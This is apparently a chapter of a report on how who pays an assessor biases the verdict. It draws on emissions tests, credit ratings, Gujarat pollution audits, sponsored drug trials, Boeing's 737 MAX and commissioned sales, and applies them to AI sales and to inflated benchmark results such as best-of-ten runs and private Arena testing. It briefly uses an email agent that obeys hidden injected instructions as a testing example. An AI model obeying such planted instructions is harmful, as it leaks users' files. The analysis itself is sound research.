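If shopping matters in practice, assessors should be more lenient where their clients have more alternatives. Bennett and colleagues found this in New York. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, was associated with an increase of roughly 0.09 percentage points in a car's chance of passing, after the researchers adjusted for its make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so this amounts to about one extra pass for every hundred cars that should have failed. The true proportion is probably lower, because the calculation assumes that no other cars should have failed. Earlier studies of an older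 kind of emissions test, cited by Bennett and colleagues, estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed.

Crowded neighbourhoods might differ in other ways. For example, mechanics who work near each other could swap tricks for beating the test. The researchers therefore looked at 442 facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and electricity companies. These facilities have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.

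Other details fit the same explanation. Nearby rivals made little difference to the test results of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. They made more difference for cars built before 2001, because the rules for those cars gave mechanics more opportunity to erase the stored fault codes just before the test. New businesses, which had few regular customers, became more lenient than established ones when they faced competition. The study is observational, but any other explanation would have to account for all of these patterns.

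Bond issuers seem to shop for favorable ratings too. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn (2011), who found that ratings rose when a third agency entered the market. Scholl writes in an opinion article, *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, that before the 2008 financial crisis, if an employee at one agency thought a package of loans did not deserve AAA, the highest rating, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor. Scholl gives no figures for how often this happened.

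### When the bill moves from investors to issuers

The American rating agency Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this difference to compare S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched to charging issuers.

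When S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. A change in the economy cannot easily explain this, since both agencies were rating the same bonds at the same time.

However, S&P might have changed its methods in 1974 for some unrelated reason. The strongest evidence against this is that its ratings rose only where Jiang and colleagues expected a greater conflict of interest, either because the issuer was likely to pay higher fees or because its credit was weaker. A general change of method would probably have affected other bonds too. The comparison doesn't show whose ratings were more accurate, so S&P could have been too harsh when investors paid rather than too generous afterwards.

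In a later comparison cited by Duflo and colleagues, Strobl and Xia looked at companies rated by both an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Having the users of a rating pay for it may not remove the bias, because users can also want a flattering answer. Some investors must hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so they benefit if an agency overrates a risky bond whose high yield attracts them. Fazeli's draft paper *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. A business that needs a certificate for its AI system mainly to satisfy an insurer would have a similar interest in a lenient certifier, even if the business paid the fee itself.

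### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and changed much more about factory audits than who paid for them. Since 1996, a court had required factories there with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the regulator.

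The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for an inaccurate report. But auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Factories paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

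The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the existing system and randomly assigned the other 233 to a new one, which had four parts:

- The researchers chose an auditor for each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. The researchers raised this money for the study, whereas a permanent scheme would need a lasting source of funds.
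- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks of 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the original visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also arranged back-checks at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors, so they could compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

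Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from a boiler's chimney. The back-checks found that only 41% did. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of readings in the back-checks. Careless measurement would not produce readings that cluster just below the limit. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were inventing readings, so this was fraud as well as bias. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

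The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the factories under the new one. The improvement therefore cannot have come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

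The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions over readings above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of its actions over readings less than one and a half times the limit.

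The average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package because there were too few factories to test each one separately, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors with higher pay but no back-checks could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory. With back-checks but no random assignment, an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still gains from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

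Accuracy pay is the only part of the new system with some separate evidence of its effect, because it started a year later than the other parts. Reported pollution at factories under the new system had been falling during the first year, presumably because they were cleaning up. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. The other factories showed no similar jump. Something else might have changed then too, but the timing suggests that the pay made auditors more truthful.

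Scholl points out that random assignment removes assessors' incentive to compete for clients by improving their methods. Paying assessors for accuracy could restore some of that incentive if someone can check their work cheaply. Pollution readings are well suited to this because a second engineer can sample the same pipe a few days later. The work is much harder to check when an assessor needs months to understand a client's accounts, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases.

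They estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per factory and its benefits at about $7,300, but describe these figures as far from definitive. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the people doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### When the manufacturer pays for the research

Medical research depends more than a pollution reading does on the judgement of whoever designs the study and writes it up, and drug and device manufacturers pay for a growing share of it. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane systematic review, covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with studies that had other sponsors.

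Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report favourable results on whether a product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. If half of independent studies reported favourable results, about 64% of industry-sponsored ones would. The reviewers had only four papers on harms, and the estimate was too imprecise to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

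Examining a study's methods may not reveal the problem, because the reviewers found little difference between industry-sponsored and other studies on the standard checks. Industry-sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means concealing who receives which treatment. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including its choice of question, design, analysis and wording of the conclusions. A sponsor can also publish favourable results selectively, which is one reason for registering trials in advance. Similarly, an engineer who tests her email agent only against year-old attacks could then follow every rule of good testing and still get a flattering result.

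Medical Xpress also quotes the review's senior author, Lisa Bero, as saying that it provided "definitive evidence" of bias. That seems too strong, because the reviewers rated the evidence on favourable results as moderate in quality and the evidence on favourable conclusions as low. Nobody assigned sponsors at random, and companies may prefer to pay for trials of products they already expect to succeed, which would raise the share of favourable results without distorting any single study. But that would not explain why the conclusions of industry-sponsored studies agreed with their results less often than those of other studies did, with a ratio of 0.83. Some of the bias therefore seems to enter when people interpret their results.

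### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

An assessor can even be an employee of the company, rather than a contractor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, but it allows some of the manufacturers' own employees to check designs on its behalf. Boeing had employees in this role when it developed the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had allowed it to act on data from a single sensor.

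The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes several times when Boeing employees acting for the FAA failed to give it important information. In 2013, one of them agreed with a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing function, which would help Boeing avoid stricter certification and extra pilot training. In 2016, one told colleagues at Boeing he was concerned about MCAS activating repeatedly and how it responded to faulty sensor data, both of which contributed to the crashes. He did not report these concerns to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately.

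If the FAA had required pilots to train in a simulator, Boeing could have lost up to $400 million on its Southwest Airlines contract alone, according to CBS News. Boeing was also racing to compete with a new aircraft from Airbus. CBS News added that the committee's report raised concerns that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees who represented the FAA.

Unlike someone on commission, a salaried employee who reports a fault to the regulator may gain or lose nothing under the sales contract, but she still answers to managers whose programme could lose hundreds of millions of dollars. The case cannot show how much of the silence came from money and how much from deadlines, loyalty or a sincere belief that the design was safe. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations, which the committee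 took as a sign that the regulations were inadequate.

Putting every inspector on a public salary might not have solved the problem either. FAA officials gave the committee examples of FAA managers overruling the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 43% of those who responded thought the FAA delegated too much certification work to industry, and 34% named fear of retribution as one reason colleagues did not report safety issues.

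### Does reputation keep assessors honest?

Arena's ranking would lose its value if readers stopped believing it. Defenders of issuer-pays, in which the inspected company pays the assessor, say the same is true of any assessor's verdict. They argue that this gives assessors a reason to turn down clients who want an undeserved pass.

There is some evidence for this. Even in Gujarat's old system, Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Mählmann found that companies with long relationships with a rating agency got better ratings, but that bond investors partly discounted those ratings, paying less for the companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest. Clients also left Arthur Andersen after the collapse of Enron, whose accounts it had audited.

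The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the credit-rating agencies. It argues that having issuers pay for ratings gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It also points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This is relevant, but it shows only that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order. Suppose securities in the top grade should default 1% of the time and those in a lower grade 5%, but the actual rates are 10% and 30%. The order is right, but anyone who relied on the top grade has underestimated the risk tenfold. The order may be enough for a buyer choosing between two AI agents, but a hospital deciding whether to use one at all needs to know how often it fails.

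Reputation can keep an assessor honest only if she also cares what the people who rely on her verdict think of her. Car owners in New York wanted a pass, and the people who breathed the exhaust did not choose the garage. Factories in Gujarat gained from knowing which auditors were lenient. In both places, a reputation for lenient, inaccurate reports could bring an assessor more customers. Reputation is more likely to keep ratings honest when the investors who will bear the losses choose and pay for them, although the upgrades at Egan-Jones suggest that even investors may have priorities other than accuracy.

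Delayed penalties further weaken reputation as a check on inspectors. Scholl argues that the rating agencies' behavior before 2008 was predictable, because refusing business would have lost them market share at once, while any penalty would come years later and would not threaten their survival. He also notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of only $745,000. Governments can be reluctant to punish a large auditor severely when so few remain. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better in markets with only a few assessors, but add that recent American experience shows it does not reliably keep reports accurate even there.

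Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*, put Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars, and regulators had by then grounded its best-selling jet for 18 months. But even a large penalty may not deter a company that thinks disaster is unlikely. If a disaster would cost $10 billion and extra training would cost $400 million, a company that considers only money will pay for the training only if it believes the training lowers the chance of disaster by more than 4 percentage points. There is no evidence that anyone at Boeing made this calculation, but it shows how much depends on estimating the risk honestly, and motivated reasoning distorts that estimate. Managers may also have moved on before the penalty arrives. The 737 MAX's chief project engineer had left that post in March 2017 and its general manager in April 2018, both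 before the first crash.

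## What happens when the person describing a product is paid to sell it?

A salesperson is supposed to win business for her employer, whereas an auditor who flatters a client is failing at her job. Buyers know this but still depend on the salesperson for facts they can't check. Suppose she tells a company that an email agent is "secure against malicious email", although some attacks have got through. She earns a commission if the company signs, but nothing for mentioning those attacks.

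Economists have modeled how sales pay affects the advice customers get and have studied that advice in markets such as insurance and lending, but none of the evidence in this section comes from AI sales. The best evidence here that pay itself changes behavior comes from an experiment in which a bank changed how it paid some of its loan officers. The United Kingdom banned commission for financial advisers but raised the qualifications they needed at the same time, which makes the effect of pay harder to isolate.

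### Paying for what an employer can count

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that many employees earn a fixed wage, even when their employer could measure some of their output, because most jobs have several parts and paying for one draws attention away from the others. For example, supporters of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

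When someone sells AI systems, her employer can easily count the contracts she signs but not the accurate warnings she gives. Suppose she is content to work 40 hours a week for her salary and doesn't mind how she divides them. If her employer asks her to spend 30 hours selling and 10 hours checking her claims with the engineers, she has no reason to refuse. If the employer then adds a commission worth $100 for each hour of selling, she forgoes $100 for every hour she spends with the engineers. She will spend all 40 hours selling, and may work a few extra hours to earn more commission.

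An employer who wants both kinds of work should therefore pay less commission than the sales alone would justify. If the seller doesn't mind an uncertain income, and still does some of the unmeasured work without being paid extra for it, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best rate reduces to

*a* = *S* − *d* × *W*

where *S* is the value to the employer of an extra hour of selling, *W* is the value of an hour spent on accurate warnings, and *d* is the number of hours of warnings lost for each extra hour of selling. If an hour of selling is worth $100, an hour on warnings is worth $80 and each extra hour of selling displaces half an hour of warnings, the best commission is $60 an hour. If it displaces a full hour, the best commission is $20. If an hour on warnings is worth $120, the formula gives minus $20, and the employer would do better to pay no commission at all.

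The two kinds of work can also support each other. A seller who learns the product's faults may become better at selling it, in which case *d* is negative and the formula gives a higher commission. At the other extreme, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage is best if the job is worthless without the unmeasured work and if every hour spent on one task is an hour taken from the other.

In the formula, *W* is the value of warnings to the employer, which may be much less than their value to the customer. If a missing warning mostly hurts customers, and the employer rarely hears about it, *W* is small and the employer has little reason to limit commission.

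An employer can also change the job instead of the pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should put tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another. For example, an AI developer could pay a salesperson on commission to find customers and have a salaried engineer answer the customers' questions about safety.

### A $5,000 commission and a $20,000 penalty

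In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a seller who is paid to sell neglects warnings because they take time. A false claim takes no time, so her main reasons not to make one are her conscience and the risk of getting caught.

Suppose a seller knows that the email agent sometimes sends files to strangers, but a customer will sign only if she says it never does. She earns a $5,000 commission if he signs and pays a $20,000 penalty if someone discovers the lie. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected penalty is $2,000, so lying earns her $3,000 on average. If the chance is 30%, the expected penalty is $6,000, so lying costs her $1,000 on average. Lying is profitable on average only if the chance of detection is below 25%.

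The break-even point depends on the terms of her contract. If she must also return the commission when she is caught, she breaks even at a 20% chance of being caught. If only her employer pays the penalty and she keeps her commission, she profits from the lie no matter how likely she is to be caught.

Delay also helps her. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the lie eventually comes out, but a 40% chance that she will have left by then and nobody will pursue her. Her chance of paying the penalty falls to 18% and her expected penalty to $3,600, so lying is profitable again. The company could raise the penalty, but at a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $50,000 to deter her, and she may not have that much.

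This calculation assumes that she knows the claim is false. If motivated reasoning has persuaded her that it is true, she will see no penalty to weigh against the commission.

### Why a company may tolerate unsuitable sales

A company may accept some misselling, which means selling people products that don't suit them, even if false claims lead to penalties and lost customers. Inderst and Ottaviani (2008) explain why in *Misselling through Agents*. In their model, one person both finds customers and advises them. She needs commission to make the search worthwhile, but the commission also tempts her to recommend the product to everyone she finds.

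A simplified version of the model, given in an appendix, illustrates this. Suppose each attempt to find a customer costs the seller $1,250 worth of effort. Half her attempts produce an interested customer, and the product suits half of them. If she is honest, only one attempt in four ends in a sale, so the commission has to be at least $5,000 to make the effort worthwhile.

The company can't see whether a customer was suitable, but it sometimes finds out later, for example through a complaint. It can then withhold the seller's pay, though in this model it can't fine her. To keep her honest, it must also pay her a salary when she makes no sale, so that she has something to lose by recommending the product to the wrong person. If *p* is the chance that an unsuitable sale comes to light, the salary she needs for each attempt is

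*w* = $5,000 × (1 − *p*) / *p*

At a 30% chance of detection, this salary is about $11,700. She receives it for certain if she turns an unsuitable customer away. If she sells to him, she has a 70% chance of receiving the salary plus the commission, about $16,700 in total, which is worth the same on average.

Honesty is expensive because the company can't distinguish a seller who found an unsuitable customer and turned him away from one who never looked for a customer. It has to pay both. Alternatively, it could pay $2,500 for every sale, suitable or not, and no salary at all. That would cover the seller's effort, but a quarter of her attempts would end in an unsuitable sale. If the price and the customers' willingness to buy stay the same, the company gains from honest selling only when the average loss on an unsuitable sale is more than four times the salary:

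| Chance that an unsuitable sale comes to light | Salary needed per attempt | Loss per unsuitable sale above which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $45,000 | $180,000 |
| 30% | $11,700 | $46,700 |
| 50% | $5,000 | $20,000 |

In the full model, the seller is unsure whether the product suits the customer, and the company's pay scheme determines how confident she must be before she recommends it. Inderst and Ottaviani call this threshold the suitability standard. Larger penalties on the company and better detection raise the standard. It is lower when customers are harder to find, because the seller then needs more commission. A company that sells through employees sets a lower standard than an owner who sells her own product, because the owner doesn't have to pay anyone extra to be honest.

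Industry self-regulation doesn't fully solve this problem. Inderst and Ottaviani find that companies would set penalties too low even if they could impose the same ones as a government. A company counts the seller's extra salary as a cost, but for society that salary only moves money from the company to the seller.

The buyers in this model can't see the seller's pay, but they correctly guess how reliable her advice is and pay less for the product as a result. A company would therefore like to convince them that its sellers have weak incentives, because it could then charge more. But buyers have reason to doubt any pay scheme it publishes, since it could quietly reward sales in some other way. *How (not) to Pay for Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2009) distinguishes these wary buyers from naive ones, who don't realise that the adviser has a conflict of interest. Commission helps sellers exploit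 naive buyers. With wary buyers it can be an efficient way to pay for advice, although the advice is still biased.

### Insurance agents and trained customers in India

Researchers can rarely tell whether a seller's advice was bad, because they don't know what the customer needed. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar avoided this problem in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2013), a working paper later published in a journal. They trained people to pose as customers with known needs and sent them to life insurance agents in two large Indian cities. These mock customers memorised scripts, did not know what the researchers were testing, and recorded the agent's recommendation straight after each visit.

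The agents mostly sold term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies during a set period, and whole life policies, which combine cover with savings. The whole life policies were very poor value. One from the country's largest insurer cost 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years and provided at least 500,000 rupees of cover for 25 years. A term policy with 500,000 rupees of cover cost 2,767 rupees a year. A customer who bought the term policy and put the difference into government savings certificates would have more protection every year and, after 25 years, 50% more money than the whole life policy paid out.

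In 60 pilot visits, customers asked for cover against death and said they preferred to save at a bank, but agents recommended term insurance 9% of the time. In the main experiment, when term insurance suited the customer best, 5% of agents recommended only term insurance and 74% recommended only whole life. Some agents made plainly false claims, such as that term insurance was only for government employees.

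The researchers randomly varied what customers needed and what they said they had heard. Agents were 12 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their advice if the customer needed it, and 10 points more likely if the customer said they had heard it was good. Agents went along with mistaken beliefs even when correcting them would have earned them a higher commission, presumably because contradicting a customer might lose the sale.

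Customers who said they knew the different types of policy got somewhat better advice. Agents were about 10 percentage points more likely to recommend term insurance to them, although this result was only borderline significant. But agents usually recommended term insurance in addition to whole life, not in place of it, and customers' knowledge made no significant difference to whether agents recommended term insurance alone. Some customers needed term insurance but had heard that whole life was good. Agents were about 10 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their advice if these customers said they had heard this from another agent rather than a friend.

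The experiment shows that the agents gave bad advice, but not how much of the problem came from commission, because all of them worked on commission and there was no salaried group to compare them with. Some may have believed what they said, since the official study guide for Indian insurance agents describes whole life insurance as a product that customers can't replicate in any other way. In the published version, Anagol and colleagues add that agents appeared to aim for the highest premiums, and therefore the highest commissions, which is consistent with a commission motive but doesn't measure its effect.

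### Loan officers paid by volume

A large American bank moved some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on the volume of loans they made (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2013, *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, an early version of the study). The bank wanted officers to look for new business, and they did. The final version, *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018), reports that the officers made 31% more loans, that the loans were 15% larger and that the default rate rose by 24%.

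If the officers had previously made 100 loans, of which 5 defaulted, they would now make 131, of which about 8 would default. This shows that volume pay can increase sales and reduce their quality, as both models predict. The bank didn't necessarily lose money, because interest on the additional good loans could outweigh the losses.

The bank would have struggled to spot the decline from the loan files. The observable characteristics of approved loans did not change, yet more of the loans defaulted, and a model of default risk based on the bank's data stopped predicting which ones would. A loan officer learns things about a borrower that aren't in the file, such as whether he answers questions evasively. When paid by volume, officers relied more on the recorded facts, so they seem to have stopped using some of the knowledge that had kept bad borrowers out.

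In a 2014 draft, Agarwal and Ben-David found that poor loans were more common among those made at the end of the month. Loan officers may have relaxed their standards to reach a monthly total. A software seller just short of her quarterly quota faces similar pressure.

These officers judged borrowers for their own employer, whereas a salesperson describes a product to a customer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how pay affects judgement than about how it affects what people tell buyers.

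### False claims about OxyContin

Sales staff at Purdue Pharma made false claims about the safety of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. In 2007, an affiliated company pleaded guilty in a US federal court to misbranding the drug with intent to defraud or mislead. It admitted that some supervisors and employees had promoted OxyContin as less addictive and less likely to be abused than other painkillers. Purdue paid its sales representatives bonuses that encouraged them to increase sales in their territories.

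The guilty plea shows that staff made the claims, but not that the bonuses caused them. Because supervisors were involved too, representatives on a flat salary might have repeated the same message. Separating the effect of pay from that of instructions would require comparing representatives who had the same training but different bonuses.

The case also shows that expertise gives an audience only limited protection. The representatives were talking to doctors, who knew much more about medicine than the typical insurance customer knows about insurance. But a doctor can't estimate a drug's addiction rate from a handful of patients. If 5% of patients became addicted, a doctor who prescribed the drug to ten people would have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of seeing no addiction. By the time the harm was obvious, the representative could have collected several years of bonuses.

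### Banning, capping and disclosing commission

At the start of 2013, the United Kingdom banned investment advisers from accepting commission on new advice from the companies whose investments they recommended. Advisers had to agree a fee with the client instead. A 2014 review for the financial regulator found that sales had moved away from products that used to pay high commission, which suggests that commission had influenced what advisers recommended. But the same reform required advisers to have better qualifications, so the ban may not explain the whole shift.

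The main concern about the ban on commission was that it would reduce access to advice. Commission hides the cost of advice in the price of the product, whereas a fee is visible and can be large compared with a small investment. Advisers still had costs to cover after the ban, and some customers who had paid them through commission were unwilling or unable to pay a fee. In 2016, a review by the Treasury and the regulator concluded that the market served wealthier people well but that advice was often too expensive for people with small sums to invest.

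Whether this loss of access is harmful depends on how good the lost advice was. An Indian family that gives up on an agent and buys no life insurance could be worse off than if it had bought an overpriced policy. Anagol and colleagues quote a magazine article from 1906: "Men do not insure of their own free will." Their experiment did not measure how many people would go uninsured without agents. A family that would have bought term insurance anyway would probably be better off without the agent's advice.

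A cap on commission may leave the bias in place if it limits only the percentage. At one Indian bank that sold policies for an insurer, first-year commission could reach 35% of the premium on savings policies and 25% on term policies. At those rates, an agent could earn up to about 8,800 rupees on the savings policy described above and 700 on the term policy. Even if the regulator capped both rates at 25%, the agent could still earn nine times as much on the savings policy, because its premium is nine times as large.

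Rules that cover only some products can also push sellers toward others. From July 2010, Indian insurance agents had to disclose their commission on policies that invested customers' savings in shares. Anagol and colleagues sent customers to ask about these policies before and after the change. Agents recommended the policies in 80% to 90% of visits before it and in 40% to 65% afterwards. They switched to whole life policies, which also paid high commission and had no disclosure rule, and did not recommend more term insurance. The mix of agents visited changed somewhat between the two periods, but after the researchers adjusted for this, there was still a drop of about 19 percentage points.

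Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, likewise warn that mandatory disclosure and caps on commission can have unintended effects on welfare. In their model, commission makes an adviser respond to suppliers' interests. This can bias her advice, but it can also be useful, for instance by steering customers to a supplier with lower costs.

### How far this applies to AI sales

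AI products share several features that made misselling easy in these markets. They are complex, and a buyer's trial can miss a rare failure that appears months after the sale. A customer who discovers a leaked file might blame his own settings or never trace the leak to the agent. The chance that a seller is caught making a false claim could therefore be well below 25%, the point at which the lie in the earlier example stops being profitable. That chance also depends on how often regulators pursue such claims.

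The Indian agents' habit of agreeing with customers is a particular concern for AI. Suppose a manager has read that AI agents can work without supervision and wants to buy one for that purpose. The seller can close the deal without making a false claim, just by not correcting him, and her employer might never find out that the subject came up.

Many large buyers of AI are in a stronger position than an Indian family choosing life insurance. They can employ security specialists, test the product themselves, and demand a contract that makes the developer pay for failures. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, better detection and larger penalties both raise the suitability standard. However, the small benefit that knowledgeable customers got in India and the doctors' experience with OxyContin suggest that general expertise is not enough, and that buyers also need evidence of how often the particular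 product fails.

Repeat contracts also give sellers a reason to be honest. An insurance agent earned most of her commission in the first year, but some AI sellers' pay depends on customers continuing to use the product. Like a commission that the company can take back, this arrangement can reduce a seller's pay when the product has a fault, but only if the customer notices the fault while the seller still has the account.

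Inderst and Ottaviani suggest that finding customers is harder for new products and for companies entering a market, which would mean steeper commission and lower standards. A well-known developer whose customers come to it unprompted has less need to reward sellers for finding them, so it can more easily pay its sellers mostly by salary. A start-up competing for the same customers may not be able to do the same.

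A developer could also separate selling from advice, a step supported by both models, by having an engineer who earns no commission answer questions about safety. She would have no direct stake in the sale, but she would still work for the seller's employer, and in Moore and colleagues' experiment, agents on a fixed fee also leaned toward their own side. And if the developer's benchmark results are too favourable, even a careful and honest engineer who passes them on will mislead the customer.

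## How far do AI developers' own benchmark results flatter their systems?

A developer can raise a benchmark score without improving its system. It can pick an easier test, enter a specially tuned version of the model, change the test harness, allow more attempts, count doubtful outputs as successes, or publish only the results it likes. Most of these choices have legitimate uses, and none of them requires publishing a false figure. In cases from 2026, a change of method moved a score by from about 3 points to more than 60.

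Researchers have documented these effects in AI itself, so we don't have to infer them from evidence about garages or insurance agents. But the evidence consists of an audit of one public ranking, individual cases and a computer simulation, and none of it compares testers who were paid differently. It can show how much a choice changed a score, but not why someone made that choice.

### The best of ten runs

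If the email agent obeys 5% of hidden instructions on average, an engineer who tests it on 500 new emails should expect 25 failures, but the actual number will vary by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that variation, is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 500), or about 1 percentage point. She might measure 4% in one run and 6% in the next, even though the agent hasn't changed.

If she makes ten independent runs and publishes the lowest result, she will report about 3.5% on average, because the best of ten tends to fall about 1.5 standard errors below the true rate. The effect grows with the number of runs and shrinks as each test gets larger:

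| Runs made | Average best result, 500 emails per run | Average best result, 5,000 emails per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| 27 | 3.1% | 4.4% |

These figures hold only if each run uses new emails. Running the same 500 again would give more similar results, so there would be less to gain from picking the best run.

Developers often choose between versions of a model, not just between runs of the same one, and picking the best result is then partly legitimate because some versions really are better. Suppose ten versions have true failure rates that average 5% and typically differ from that average by 1 point. The version that does best on 500 emails would fail on about 2.9% of them, but its true failure rate would be about 3.9%, so roughly half of the apparent improvement is luck. If the engineer tests that version again on new emails, she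 should get about 3.9%, and a developer that publishes this second result has not flattered its system.

Selection can occur without anyone planning ten runs. An engineer who gets 6% may suspect a fault in the harness, find one, fix it and run the test again. If she gets 4%, she may see no reason to look. Each correction is sound, but she makes them only after bad results, so her published figures will tend to be too good. If she had to register her tests before running them, outsiders could at least count the runs.

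### Private tests on the Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Arena's ranking, then called Chatbot Arena, using combined records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers had tested several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names, without having to publish the scores of the versions they dropped. For January to March 2025, it counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google, plus another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. It found none from academic laboratories.

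Arena scores each model on its wins and losses, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale for such scores, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one with an 11-point lead about 52%.

Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about how much private testing raises scores. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that trying 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. They also report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions elsewhere in the paper, but the two figures can't both be right if the versions vary by the same amount in both cases. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

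The gain from choosing the best of several versions depends on how much their scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies that scores typically differ from their average by about 27 points, whereas LMArena's figure implies about 5. Chance in the voting alone would produce a spread close to 5 points. LMArena therefore seems to have estimated the gain from luck, while Singh and colleagues also allowed for real differences between versions.

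Singh and colleagues then tried it on the live ranking by submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. But a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would still have gained four places from that noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, and chance is less likely to explain that gap.

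LMArena also pointed out that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test such models if there was capacity, and that it published a score only for the model a developer released. But a developer can see its private scores before choosing which model to release. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address the paper's argument.

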